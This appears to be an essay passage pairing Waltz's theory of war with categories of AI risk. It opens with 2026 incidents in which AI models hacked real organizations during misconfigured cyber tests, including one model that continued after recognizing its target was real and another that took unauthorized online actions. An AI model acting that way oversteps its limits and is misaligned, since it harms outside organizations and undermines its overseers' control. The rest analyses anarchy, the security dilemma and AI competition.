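In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed accidents that make a good test of the pairing. After OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that versions of the company's Claude model had entered the computer systems of three real organizations in six of 141,006 test runs.

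In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target's computers. Anthropic had told Claude that the test environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside contractor that ran the environment, had misunderstood each other, and neither noticed. In one exercise, the fictional company by coincidence had the same name as a real website, which Claude mistook for its target.

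Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a model alignment failure. It said that both it and Irregular had missed chances to prevent them, and that it would make repairs as if it alone were responsible.

The other developers cited misconfigurations instead. Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for a similar breach by one of Meta's models. Meta had learned of the breach from Irregular and promised a full account once it had the facts. OpenAI also reported a breach in Irregular's environment, separate from the attack on Hugging Face, and attributed the internet access to a misconfiguration.

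Google was the last company to disclose such incidents. On September 18, it confirmed a newspaper report that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Heather Adkins, its vice-president of security engineering, said that developers must train powerful models to act responsibly, and pointed out that Gemini had stopped in all three cases. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google had seen no need to announce the incidents because it believed its safeguards had worked.

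Irregular confirmed that all these breaches came from the same problem. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the contractor describes tests with many components and a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, and argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access. An outside expert told The Record that the post gave no dates and named nobody responsible for the repairs, so readers could not check it. All of these companies have an interest in where the blame falls, which is a reason to treat their explanations with some caution.

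#### Was it a normal accident?

Perrow's first condition, complex interactions, seems to be present. A fictional company with a real company's name does no harm in a sealed test, and an open internet connection might have done no harm if Claude had known about it. But Claude had been told, falsely, that there was no connection, which gave it a reason to treat real computers as part of the exercise.

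Tight coupling is harder to find. Some of the damage did happen fast. In one incident, software that Claude had put online ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. But the testers could have stopped the tests at any time, unlike reactor operators, who have to deal with an overheating core. The earliest incident dated from April, so the evidence sat in Anthropic's records for about three months. A letter from Rep. Casar's office in the U.S. Congress says that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the problem. People had set the short turnaround, which may have made checks easier to skip, though that is a guess.

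The missing precautions were also ordinary. Anthropic says that someone could have checked the internet connections beforehand, watched the logs during the tests or reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. High-reliability theorists would recommend all of these. It doesn't take much hindsight to see that someone should check whether a supposedly isolated machine is isolated, although missing checks are easier to spot after an investigation. Better practice would probably have prevented these incidents, which favors an organizational explanation over Perrow's.

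#### Whose organization was at fault?

The organizational explanation is weak when applied to particular developers. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google have different owners, leaders and attitudes to risk, yet all four had the same kind of accident. If a cause has to account for differences, as Waltz required when he compared 1910 with 1914, the character of each developer can't explain an outcome they shared. Their shared contractor is a better explanation. All four may have had the same bad habit of trusting a contractor's setup without checking it, but that would be a weakness of the industry, and the second image is supposed to separate good states from bad ones.

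The developers did differ in how they found and disclosed the incidents. Anthropic searched for incidents and published them within a week of finding them. Meta heard about its incident from the contractor. Google said nothing publicly for several weeks after Irregular informed the affected developers in late July, then confirmed what a newspaper had already reported. Safety culture is a plausible explanation for these differences, but legal advice or commercial worries might also explain them.

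#### What the companies changed

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that in late August the company announced it would resume testing, with plans for tighter containment and monitoring and new rules for outside testers, and that it reassigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. High-reliability theory favors measures like these. Irregular did something closer to Perrow's advice and simplified the system. According to Semafor, it cut off all internet access for the models it tests. That removes the hazard, but by Irregular's own argument it also makes some tests less realistic.

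Fixing the organizations might not have been enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfiguration can't explain those actions. Opus 4.7, one of the models in the July report, had also continued after recognizing that its target was real. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had failed to reveal "misalignment of this severity". It has since added tests that deliberately reproduce a misconfigured exercise to find out how a model behaves when people make such a mistake.

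### Where the pairing breaks down

Governments choose to go to war, even if they feel they have little choice, but nobody chooses an accident. The liberal cure depends on there being a choice, because Kant wanted to give it to the people who would suffer from the war, who could then refuse. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular decided to break into three organizations, so nobody there could have refused to do it.

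The comparison works better one step earlier, when people decide how long to test a system and whether to check a contractor's work. The managers who make those decisions may gain from speed while strangers bear most of the risk, and Bright said much the same about the landowning families and their wars. A liberal remedy would be to give some power over launches to people who don't profit from them. This might well make accidents rarer, but it would do so by making people more careful, not by stopping them from doing something they wanted to do.

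Some failures also have little to do with how an organization is run. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, had a blind spot that amateurs could use to beat it. Researchers found the flaw only by building another program to search for weaknesses, and it is hard to see anything careless in what KataGo's developers did. Other failures have both technical and organizational causes. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI described a coding error that reversed the reward in a training run, so that the model learned to produce the sexually explicit text it was supposed to avoid. The error lasted until the run ended because the researchers were asleep. A good safety culture can help people stop such a bug sooner, even if it could not have prevented it. The researchers suggested borrowing an idea from Toyota, whose workers can pull a cord to stop the assembly line.

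Perrow raises a different difficulty, because he attributed accidents to how a system's parts fit together rather than to the character of the institution. He thought even a well-run nuclear plant would eventually have a serious accident. This resembles Waltz's case against the second image more than the second image itself. Waltz suspected that conflict comes partly from the relations among states, in which case improving each state would not be enough. Perrow made a similar argument about valves, alarms and operators. For the worst cases, including nuclear power, he recommended abandoning the technology. Among second-image thinkers, only the Marxists come close to that, since they expected the state itself to disappear.

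The pairing therefore holds only for accidents that a better-run developer would have avoided. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's category of accident is wider, because they define it by what the machine does.

### Should democracies lead in AI?

The second image also appears in AI debates in its literal form, as a claim about states. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear lead in powerful AI. The coalition would secure its supply of chips, hold back its adversaries' supply, and use AI to achieve military superiority, then offer to share the benefits of AI with a growing number of countries in return for their support. Amodei didn't think AI would favor democracy by itself, and he worried that it would give autocrats better tools for propaganda and surveillance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former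 OpenAI researcher, made a related case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought a comfortable American lead over China would also reduce accidents, because it would leave time to make AI safe.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, replied to Amodei in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that such a race would be suicidal, because nobody knows how to control the systems it would produce. If he is right, it makes little difference which kind of government wins. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raised another objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expected a state that saw a rival approaching dominance in AI to sabotage the rival's projects before the rival could finish them.

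Waltz's objections to Wilson apply fairly directly to this proposal, though he never wrote about it. In his 2001 preface, he wrote that Americans find it hard to believe that their power worries other countries even when they mean well. A government in Beijing that accepted every word of Amodei's essay would still have to consider what the coalition might do under its next leaders. Amodei's offer to share the benefits helps only if the countries that accept it expect the sharing to continue. Waltz wrote that under anarchy a state can't be sure that today's friend won't be tomorrow's enemy. He also thought that people in democracies tend to see their own country as good whatever it does, which makes them poor judges of how threatening it looks.

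Amodei is partly concerned with what a government could do to its own people with AI that watches everyone all the time. Waltz's argument doesn't address this, because he was explaining wars between states. A person can agree with Waltz that democracy is a weak guarantee of peace and still much prefer that dictators not get such systems first. Waltz himself thought democracies probably have fewer faults than other governments.

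A person can also want their country to lead without relying on a second-image argument. ETV Bharat reports that when President Trump rejected limits on AI development in September 2026, he said he was more concerned about the United States losing its lead over China. A realist could share that concern regardless of the two countries' constitutions.

By then Amodei was calling for the whole industry to slow down, and Anthropic said it supported a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to the pace of development. Verification is most useful between parties who don't trust each other's character. A policy that relies on it therefore depends less on the second image than Amodei's 2024 plan did, though someone could support both and want the democracies to be ahead when the slowdown begins.

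## What is a permissive cause, and does it explain anything?

Waltz argued against relying on good states because each of them would still have to worry about what the others might do. He took this worry from Rousseau and developed it over two chapters into the third image. In his last chapter he called anarchy a permissive cause of war, and critics have asked ever since whether that is a cause at all.

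### Five hunters and a hare

Rousseau imagined that people in an early state of nature lived mostly apart and had little reason to fight. As their numbers grew, they sometimes had to cooperate or starve. In Waltz's retelling, five hungry men who can barely talk to one another agree to trap a stag. A fifth of the stag would satisfy each of them, but so would a hare. When a hare comes within reach, one man grabs it, and the stag escapes.

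Spinoza would have blamed the man's defective reason. Rousseau, as Waltz reads him, thought reason could lead the man either to cooperate or to chase the hare. He would be better off in the long run if the five learned to rely on each other. But if he lets the hare go, the man beside him may chase it, and then he'll have neither hare nor stag. To cooperate safely, all five would have to see their interest the same way, choose the same method, agree at once on what to do about a hare, and be certain nobody would waver. Waltz granted that perfectly rational men would have no such trouble, but he thought this was irrelevant.

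Waltz gave no numbers, but an invented example can illustrate how much the hunters must trust one another. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 1, and a failed hunt is worth nothing. The hunters catch the stag only if all five stay at their posts, and anyone who leaves is sure of a hare. If each of the other four stays with probability p, independently of the rest, all four stay with probability p⁴. Staying is then worth 4p⁴ on average, and leaving is worth 1. Staying is therefore better on average only if 4p⁴ is greater than 1, which means p must be above about 0.71.

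A hunter who thinks each companion is 70 percent reliable should therefore take the hare, even though a share of the stag is worth four times as much. At 80 percent, staying is worth about 1.64, so he should stay. Hunters in larger groups need to trust each companion more, even if the stag is larger and each share is still worth 4.

| Number of hunters | How reliable each of the others must be |
|---|---|
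| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 20 | 93% |

The same five men in the same forest can settle into either staying or deserting, because each does best by doing what he expects all the others to do. An authority could also change the payoffs. If it caught half the deserters and took their hares, deserting would be worth only 0.5 on average, and the required reliability would fall from 71 to 59 percent.

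### From hunters to states

To apply the story to states, Rousseau had to treat each state as a single actor. He thought he could do so where citizens are so attached to their country that its decisions are really theirs, or where a ruler is strong enough to impose his decisions. Waltz added that modern nationalism had spread that attachment over areas much larger than the city-states Rousseau had in mind. In a war, even people who dislike the policy usually go along with it.

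Rousseau argued that a well-governed state can still be a danger to others. What its citizens jointly want may be good for all of them, but to the rest of the world it is only one state's wish. Kant hoped that good republics would voluntarily obey a common law, but Rousseau expected states to interpret an unclear and unenforced law in their own favor. He thought this would lead to war even if all of them wanted to be just.

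The argument has a gap here, because the stag hunt ends in hunger rather than a fight. Waltz acknowledged this at the end of his chapter on Rousseau, where he wrote that there was no obvious logical relation between the claim that anarchy brings no automatic harmony and the claim that war among independent states is inevitable. He tried to connect the two claims in the next chapter.

Waltz's economic example was a tariff war. Under fairly common conditions, country B can make itself richer by taxing imports from country A. A can then recover part of its loss by taxing B's goods, and B can retaliate. The two countries' total welfare falls at every step, although each tariff makes sense to the government that imposes it. Waltz argued that the same pursuit of profit can do good inside a country, because a government can set rules for it. He thought that calling the tariffs irrational would hide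 that similar people were facing a similar problem in a different setting.

States can use deadly force as well as tariffs. Someone attacked by thieves on Main Street can hope for help from the police, and Waltz thought this hope was strong enough that ordinary citizens don't bother to carry arms. States have no police to call, so they arm themselves and look for allies. Hiero, who ruled Syracuse in the third century BC, was an ally of Rome, but he sent help to its enemy, Carthage, when the Romans became too successful. He had a reason to do this even if he didn't hate the Romans. According to the historian Polybius, he wanted Carthage to survive so that no single power could do whatever it liked.

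### Robbers and police

In his last chapter, Waltz explained what sort of cause anarchy is by comparing war with bank robbery. Wanting a million dollars does not cause him to rob a bank, he wrote, but if banks were easier to rob, people with such desires would rob many more of them. To explain why one person robbed one bank, an investigator has to look at that person's greed, boldness and disrespect for the rules, which are efficient causes. An investigator trying to explain why robberies have increased across a city may learn more by looking at weak policing, which is a permissive cause.

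In Waltz's account, war has the same two kinds of cause. Whether state A attacks state B depends on factors from the first two images, such as the states' size, location, interests, governments and past relations. Anarchy belongs to the third image, and Waltz warned that it matters differently from what people usually call a cause.

Waltz supposed that high enough obstacles would keep nine out of ten would-be bank robbers in lawful work, while the tenth would rob a bank anyway. In this comparison, the permissive cause affects how often robberies happen, and nobody expects the police to make them impossible. But on the same page he summed up his view by writing that "wars occur because there is nothing to prevent them", which sounds like a stronger claim, that anarchy makes war possible. Waltz did not separate the two claims, and several of his critics attack only the stronger one.

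### Wars of greed and wars of fear

A state may go to war because another state has something it wants. King Francis I of France supposedly said that he and the emperor Charles V had no differences, since they both wanted control of Italy. The efficient cause of such a war is each ruler's desire for Italy, and the permissive cause is that nobody can stop either ruler from trying to take it. A strong authority above them might have kept the peace, but both would still have wanted Italy.

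Waltz contrasted this with a preventive war. State A sees state B growing stronger and attacks now because it fears that in ten years it will be unable to defend itself. A may not want anything that B has, and it would have no reason to fight if it had a reliable protector. Removing anarchy would therefore take away A's motive as well as its opportunity, which is why Waltz said that the efficient cause of such a war derives from the permissive one.

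The German government in 1914 is a common example. Some of its generals expected Russia to finish a large rearmament program around 1917 and thought Germany had a better chance of winning before then. Historians disagree about how much this fear mattered. Waltz mentioned that after the Second World War, a few people in the United States wanted to drop the atomic bomb on the likely future enemy before it could build its own, though that war never happened.

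### Could anything rule war out?

In *On the Causes of War* (1996), the international relations theorist Hidemi Suganami separates three questions: what conditions must be present for any war to occur, under what circumstances wars have occurred more often, and how a particular war came about. Waltz's efficient causes explain how particular wars come about, and his bank robber example illustrates a claim about frequency. His remark that there is nothing to prevent war looks like a claim about what must be present for any war, and Suganami thinks it fails.

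Pechlivanis (2012), in *Anarchy and War*, sets out Suganami's argument that the absence of something makes war possible only if its presence would make war impossible. Anarchy could therefore be *the* permissive cause of war only if some "anti-war device" in the international environment would rule war out completely, and Suganami thinks no such device could exist. Pechlivanis adds that a world government would not be one, because civil wars happen under governments.

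Waltz had practically conceded this in 1959. He wrote that a world government would no doubt have civil wars if it were ineffective. He recognized that an effective one would have none by definition, and he called such statements as trivial as they are true. He also pointed out that there would be no more *international* wars under a world government. But reclassifying a war as civil doesn't make it less deadly. The Taiping Rebellion, inside the Chinese empire between 1850 and 1864, killed perhaps 20 million people, more than any war between states in that century.

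Suganami also thinks that Waltz unfairly favored his own image, the third. If the lack of an anti-war device among states is a permissive cause, then so is the lack of an inborn mechanism that stops human beings from fighting. *Questioning Kenneth N. Waltz (1924-2013)* (Humphreys and Suganami 2015) presents an imaginary doctoral examination in which an examiner raises this problem and a fictional Waltz replies that he has nothing to add. Suganami's *Understanding Man, the State, and War* (2009) traces some of Waltz's errors to his attempt to combine all three images into one picture of world politics.

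These objections seem right. Many safeguards are missing from the world, and Waltz gives no good reason for singling out one that would not have been completely reliable. Saying that nothing prevents war under anarchy is also an exaggeration, because fear of losing sometimes deters governments. But none of this refutes the claim about frequency. Although a skilled burglar can open most locks, a street without locks will probably have more burglaries.

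Pechlivanis compares Waltz to someone who says that a sick man died because he took no medicine, when he really died of his illness. That would be a silly answer to a doctor who asked what was wrong with the man. But if the same disease strikes two towns and only one has the medicine, the lack of medicine explains very well why more people die in the other town.

### The same anarchy in 1910 and 1914

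Waltz dismissed human nature as an explanation because it was the same in the peace of 1910 and the war of 1914. Anarchy was also the same in both years, and Pechlivanis calls this an obvious contradiction in Waltz's argument.

Waltz answered that he had never meant to explain particular wars. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), which drew on his *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he wrote that anarchy explains why war keeps recurring, but that explaining any given war requires looking at the situations, characters and interactions of the states involved. He noted that groups as different as tribes, petty principalities, empires, nations and street gangs had all fought wars, and inferred that something in their common situation must be partly responsible.

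This reply removes the contradiction but creates another problem. If a constant can explain why wars keep happening, human nature can explain it as well as anarchy can. And possibility doesn't imply recurrence, as an examiner in Humphreys and Suganami's dialogue points out. Tossing twenty heads in a row is always possible, but it happens only about once in a million tries. Waltz needs to show that war is reasonably likely under anarchy and would be less likely without anarchy.

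Waltz's own examples suggest how he could separate the effects of human nature from those of anarchy. He could compare a well-policed town with the world of states, since human beings are much the same in both and only the town has police. The thieves on Main Street and the tariff war both rely on a comparison of this kind. Comparing 1910 with 1914 wouldn't help, because neither human nor anarchic conditions changed between those years. The comparison between town and states is still far from perfect, because states are not people. Spinoza noticed that individuals have to sleep and often fall ill, which leaves them at each other's mercy, while states can guard themselves all the time. States might therefore need a government less than individuals do.

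#### Two great powers or five

By 1988, Waltz had defined the structure of the international system so that it varied with the number of great powers. He thought a theory of structure should explain how such changes affect "the expected frequency of war", which is a question about rates.

Waltz argued that a world with several great powers is more dangerous than one with two, partly because of how much allies depend on each other. In 1914, Germany needed Austria-Hungary so badly that it had to follow when Austria-Hungary marched, and Russia was tied to France in a similar way. In 1956, Britain and France tried to present the United States with an accomplished fact by attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal. The United States refused to support them and put heavy financial pressure on Britain. It could do this because it depended much less on Britain and France for its security than they depended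 on the United States for theirs.

In a world with two great powers, each also knows who its main opponent is. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Truman could not dismiss Korea as a faraway country, as Neville Chamberlain had dismissed Czechoslovakia in 1938. Waltz admitted that two rivals who watch each other this closely are likely to overreact, at worst wasting weapons and perhaps fighting some limited wars. He considered this less dangerous than the miscalculations of a world with many powers, though a limited war could still devastate the country where it was fought, as it did Korea.

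This argument is better than saying that war is always possible, because evidence could count against it. But there is little evidence to test it with, because modern history has only one clear period with two great powers, and both had nuclear weapons for most of it. *Internal combustion*, a review of Suganami's book in Times Higher Education, argues that Waltz's emphasis on anarchy was too tied to the Cold War to explain the disorder after 1989. Much of that disorder was civil war, though, which Waltz's theory was not meant to cover.

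The argument about great powers also doesn't quite show that anarchy explains war. If two great powers fight less often than five, the number of powers accounts for the difference, since anarchy is present in both cases.

### Did Waltz dismiss agency twice?

Rolf (2025), in *What's wrong with these pictures?*, finds a contradiction between Waltz's 1959 and 1979 books. The first argued that agency could not explain why war and peace vary because agency is constant, while the second argued that it could not explain why war constantly recurs because agency varies. Rolf considers the contradiction fatal and thinks it still confuses the debate over Russia's war against Ukraine.

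Waltz has a partial defense, because "agency" covers several different things. In 1959 he called human nature constant, while his later examples of variety were governments, economic systems and ideologies. Those claims are consistent. Waltz also seems to have applied a single rule, that a cause should vary when its effect varies and stay constant when its effect does.

War can look constant or varied, depending on the period one chooses. It varies between 1910 and 1914 but is constant over three thousand years. Waltz could therefore dismiss human nature as an explanation by choosing a short period, and the character of states by choosing a long one. He could also have dismissed anarchy by choosing the short period.

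The argument from variety is weak for another reason. Wars may recur without a common deeper cause, simply because there are many reasons to fight and, at any given time, some government has one. Houses keep burning down because of faulty wiring, cigarettes and lightning, and nobody concludes that one deeper cause lies behind all the fires. A town without a fire brigade may well lose more houses, but finding that out requires comparing it with a town that has one.

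### A world of cops

Randall Schweller, a realist himself, thinks anarchy and the desire to survive are not enough to produce general conflict. In a 1996 article that Pechlivanis quotes, Schweller says states fear each other because some of them may be predators. If every state only wanted to keep what it had, there would be "a world of all cops and no robbers".

In 1959, Waltz mostly agreed, writing that peaceful countries have to arm only if some countries are willing to use force to get their way and no authority can stop them. If all states wanted simply to survive, he said, none of them would need military forces. By 1988 he was making the stronger claim that a state of war exists even if all states seek only their own safety. He may have meant constant suspicion, since Rousseau, whom he had followed on this subject, distinguished a "state of war" from actual fighting.

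Schweller and Waltz disagree less than they first appear to, because a peaceful state can't always tell whether other states are peaceful. Waltz raised this problem about the liberals' well-governed states, and it could also arise in Schweller's peaceful world, even if that world contained no predatory states.

A simple calculation shows how likely a state might have to think a rival's attack is before it would start a preventive war. Suppose state A holds territory worth 100 and any war costs it 20. If A attacks B now, it has a 60 percent chance of keeping the territory for good, so attacking is worth 60 − 20 = 40. If A waits and B attacks later, A has only a 30 percent chance, so that outcome is worth 30 − 20 = 10. If q is the probability that B will attack, waiting is worth 100(1 − q) + 10q, or 100 − 90q. Attacking now is therefore better for A only if q is greater than two-thirds.

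With these invented numbers, A should wait unless it thinks B is at least twice as likely to attack as to leave it alone. If A puts the chance of attack at 10 percent, waiting is worth 91, far more than attacking. Other numbers could lower the threshold, but as long as war would harm A, it needs at least some suspicion of B, whether or not B deserves it. A government usually bases that suspicion at least partly on what it knows of the other state's leaders, institutions and past behavior. So even preventive wars, which are the best case for the third image, depend on the first two.

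### Is anarchy what states make of it?

Alexander Wendt gave anarchy an even smaller role. In a 1992 article that Pechlivanis quotes, he argued that self-help (each state's reliance on its own power for protection) is an institution and not an essential feature of anarchy. States learn it from how they treat each other, and they could learn something else. His *Social Theory of International Politics* has a chapter on three "cultures" of anarchy, in which states regard each other as enemies, rivals or friends. For example, there is no authority above the United States, Britain or North Korea, but the American government worries much more about North Korea's nuclear warheads than about Britain's, even though Britain has more.

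The stag hunt supports Wendt, since hunters without a government can settle into either loyalty or desertion. Waltz had noticed something similar when he drew on game theory. He wrote that states might all work together to make the largest possible pie, or might be so intent on dividing the existing one that they forget they could make more. They might even decide not to play. But he thought no state could choose freely among these games, because its choice depends on what the others are doing.

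This is a good answer to a single state that wants to opt out of power politics. It is a weaker answer to Wendt, who was interested in what states create together. If a group of states has long been friendly, each member's dependence on what the others do may help keep them friendly.

Humphreys and Suganami raise a related difficulty in their dialogue's second scene, set in 1967. Their fictional Waltz, who considers the American war in Vietnam a mistake, says a state that acts foolishly is likely to be punished. His visitors ask who could punish a state as powerful as the United States. Other states would have to respond sensibly, and if the American government can be foolish, so can theirs. The incentives Waltz attributes to anarchy would then work only through the decisions of particular people.

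Even so, anarchy may make trust harder to repair. Suppose the five hunters think each other 75 percent reliable, which is enough to keep them at their posts. Then an unusually hungry man runs after a hare, and everyone lowers the estimate to 65 percent. This is below the 71 percent they need, so from then on each of them takes the first hare he sees, and there are no successful hunts to restore their confidence. If an authority had been confiscating half the deserters' hares, they would have needed only 59 percent and would have kept hunting stags after the same lapse. The lack of an authority made the breakdown permanent, although it didn't cause the first desertion, and a friendly group might go for years without a desertion.

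### How often, and compared with what?

The third image is therefore a much better account of how often wars happen than of what makes them possible. Read as a claim about rates, it implies that actors will fight more often, other things being equal, if no authority can protect them and enforce their agreements. Civil wars don't refute this, any more than robberies in a well-policed city prove that the police are useless. Anarchy was constant in Europe between 1910 and 1914, but that doesn't refute the claim either, because the claim is about the difference between groups with an effective authority and groups without one.

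To test the claim, researchers would need to measure authority independently of the violence it is supposed to prevent. If they called a government effective only when there was no fighting under it, they would repeat the tautology Waltz complained about. They could instead look at whether courts can enforce their judgments and whether the state can collect taxes.

Waltz's own examples suggest that a stronger authority might have mixed results. He described how teamsters in Pennsylvania fought small-scale wars against the first oil pipelines, even though the country already had laws and courts. A government can settle such disputes, but people may also fight to control it, as the Taiping rebels did when they tried to overthrow a dynasty, and it can turn its weapons on its own people. A stronger authority may therefore reduce everyday violence and still leave a risk of very large wars over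 who controls it.

The claim that anarchy causes war also has a weaker reading. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, Adam Humphreys calls statements such as "short circuits cause fires" and "revolutions cause wars" propensity statements, because a short circuit leads to a fire only under the right conditions. If "anarchy causes war" is one of these, it could be true even if wars were rare, but it wouldn't be much use to anyone who didn't know what the conditions were.

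Humphreys and Suganami (2024) argue in *Causal Inquiry in International Relations* that all causal inquiry depends on finding evidence that can rule out competing accounts of how specific events came about. Waltz left explaining specific wars to others, so his theory seems badly placed to meet this demand, but preventive wars give his defenders a chance to meet it. Records showing that a government attacked to gain a province and never discussed its future weakness would count strongly against fear as the motive. If the records instead showed that ministers wanted no territory but expected to be defenseless in a few years, anarchy would help to explain that war. The German records from 1914 contain evidence of both fear and ambition, which is one reason historians still argue about them.

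## Is structural risk the counterpart of international anarchy?

Waltz's third image places the main cause of war in the situation states share, and structural risk places the cause of harm from AI in the situation decision-makers share. This looks like the closest of the three pairings. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe use "structure" to mean much more than the lack of an authority, including some things that Waltz deliberately excluded from his concept of structure.

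### How AI and its surroundings affect each other

Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether AI could change leaders' circumstances so much that even competent, well-meaning ones feel pressed into dangerous choices. Their main example is nuclear deterrence. A country can deter an attack if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike for it to hit back. Submarines and mobile launchers survive mainly because they are hard to find. If AI became good enough at combining data to track them, a government that only wanted to defend itself might escalate early in a crisis, before it lost its weapons, and this could lead to a war fought without any AI.

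This could happen suddenly. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and its enemy has the same chance of finding and sinking each one, independently of the others. If that chance is 50 percent, the country has a 99.9 percent chance of keeping at least one submarine. At 90 percent, it has about a 65 percent chance, and at 99 percent only about a 10 percent chance. Better tracking barely reduces the country's chance at first, then reduces it sharply. In practice, the danger might come sooner, because a method that finds one submarine will probably find the others too.

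Zwetsloot and Dafoe admit that nobody yet knows how plausible the nuclear scenario is. They argue similarly that if AI helps cyberattackers more than defenders, governments will have more reason to break into each other's networks before a crisis starts.

They also ask the reverse question, whether existing competition affects how people build and use AI. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, though commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared a car that braked too readily would look bad next to competitors' cars. The engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

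Armies can face the same kind of pressure. Bob Work, a former U.S. deputy secretary of defense, knew that autonomous weapons could cause accidents. He thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by fighting at machine speed.

Kilian adds feedback loops, in which the two effects reinforce each other. If two armies distrust each other's autonomous weapons, each may automate faster, which gives the other more reason for distrust.

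### What if one agent behaved better?

According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, a structural perspective is useful where changing one agent's behavior would leave the risk about the same. Waltz took a similar view of reforming states one at a time, because a reformed state would still have to deal with the others. On the railway theory of 1914, a gentler Kaiser would have faced the same generals and the same railway timetables.

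Still, one government could probably have prevented that particular war. Germany could have refused to back Austria-Hungary, or Austria-Hungary could have accepted Serbia's reply to its ultimatum. The theory is more convincing as a claim about the level of risk over several years, because another crisis might soon have arisen under the same timetables. Similarly, one Uber engineer who insisted on keeping the brake enabled could have saved the pedestrian's life, but other companies would still have been tempted to make their cars look smoother than they were. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write about the level of risk, so it is fairer to read them as explaining that rather than any single accident.

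The result of the test also depends on how many agents there are. One company's withdrawal changes little in a race among fifty, but it ends a race between two, so the two-company race seems to fail the test. But each company may refuse to withdraw because it can't be sure that the other will behave well afterwards. Waltz's third image is meant to explain that refusal, and it applies to two states as much as to many.

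### The same anarchy with different weapons

The trains of 1914 raise a bigger difficulty for pairing structural risk with international anarchy. Waltz's *Structural Realism after the Cold War* argues that a change of the system, such as the end of anarchy, would make his theory obsolete, but changes within the system would not. He counted new means of transport, communication and warfare as changes within the system, and considered nuclear weapons the greatest of them. By his definition, neither railways nor AI that can track submarines would alter the structure of international politics, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call the effects of both structural.

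The political scientist Robert Jervis offers a better match in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Like Waltz, he starts from anarchy, which he argues makes it hard for states to reach even the goals they all share. One reason is the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Within a country, people can put bars on their windows or avoid dark streets without making their neighbors less safe. But the strong navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid any other country's coast and cut off its colonies, so Germans could feel threatened even if nobody in London wished them harm.

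Given all this, Jervis then asked, why "are we not all dead?" He answered that the security dilemma varies in severity. It is mild where states can survive being cheated or attacked by surprise, because they can wait and see what others do. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain and Austria lived under the same anarchy, but Britain was an island with a stable government and could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent. Austria had strong neighbors and feared that foreign revolutions would spread, so it claimed a right to interfere in other states' affairs.

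Technology also affects how severe the security dilemma is. The dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask almost the same questions about AI, including whether it will make aggressive actors harder to distinguish from defensive ones. Dafoe later cited Jervis's article when writing about how technology can make war more tempting.

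The invented example of a preventive war shows how much a new weapon could matter. State A would attack only if it thought its rival at least two-thirds likely to attack. Suppose AI now makes surprise attacks so effective that A's chance of keeping its territory rises from 60 to 90 percent if it attacks first, and falls from 30 to 10 percent if its rival does. Attacking is then worth 90 − 20 = 70 to A, and waiting is worth 100(1 − q) − 10q, where q is the probability that the rival attacks. A should now attack if q is above about 27 percent. A much weaker suspicion is now enough to start a war, though anarchy and both governments' aims are the same as before.

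This also helps answer the objection that anarchy was the same in 1910 and 1914, and so can't explain why war came when it did. Weapons and transport change, so they can help explain why the risk of war rises or falls. They can't explain everything about 1914, since Europe's armies already had elaborate railway plans in 1910. But railway timetables are dangerous only where each side fears that the other will move first and nobody can guarantee a delay, and those conditions are usually absent inside one country.

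The British army applied similar reasoning to building railways in a 1903 memorandum, which Jervis quotes in a footnote. It was considering a line to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The army reasoned that if only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off, while if both did, Britain would have wasted some money but be no less safe. It therefore favored building. Jervis noticed that the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build. Arguments for staying ahead in AI can also leave out the possibility that both sides hold back.

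Where AI changes what states have reason to fear, its effects are closer to the security dilemma than to anarchy. Waltz is still relevant because states with a reliable protector would face little security dilemma.

### Rivals with a government above them

Uber's engineers felt pressure from competitors, but they were not in anarchy, because a government had authority over them. Arizona had let the company test its cars with few rules, and the state's governor suspended the tests about a week after the crash. Germany in 1914 had no government above it that could have stopped its army.

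A race between companies in one country is therefore unregulated rather than anarchic. Zwetsloot and Dafoe make a similar distinction. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change companies' incentives, and the usual obstacle is that regulators lack money or skill. Between countries, the obstacle is that no such authority exists. The same is true of a race between an American developer and a Chinese one, because no government has authority over both.

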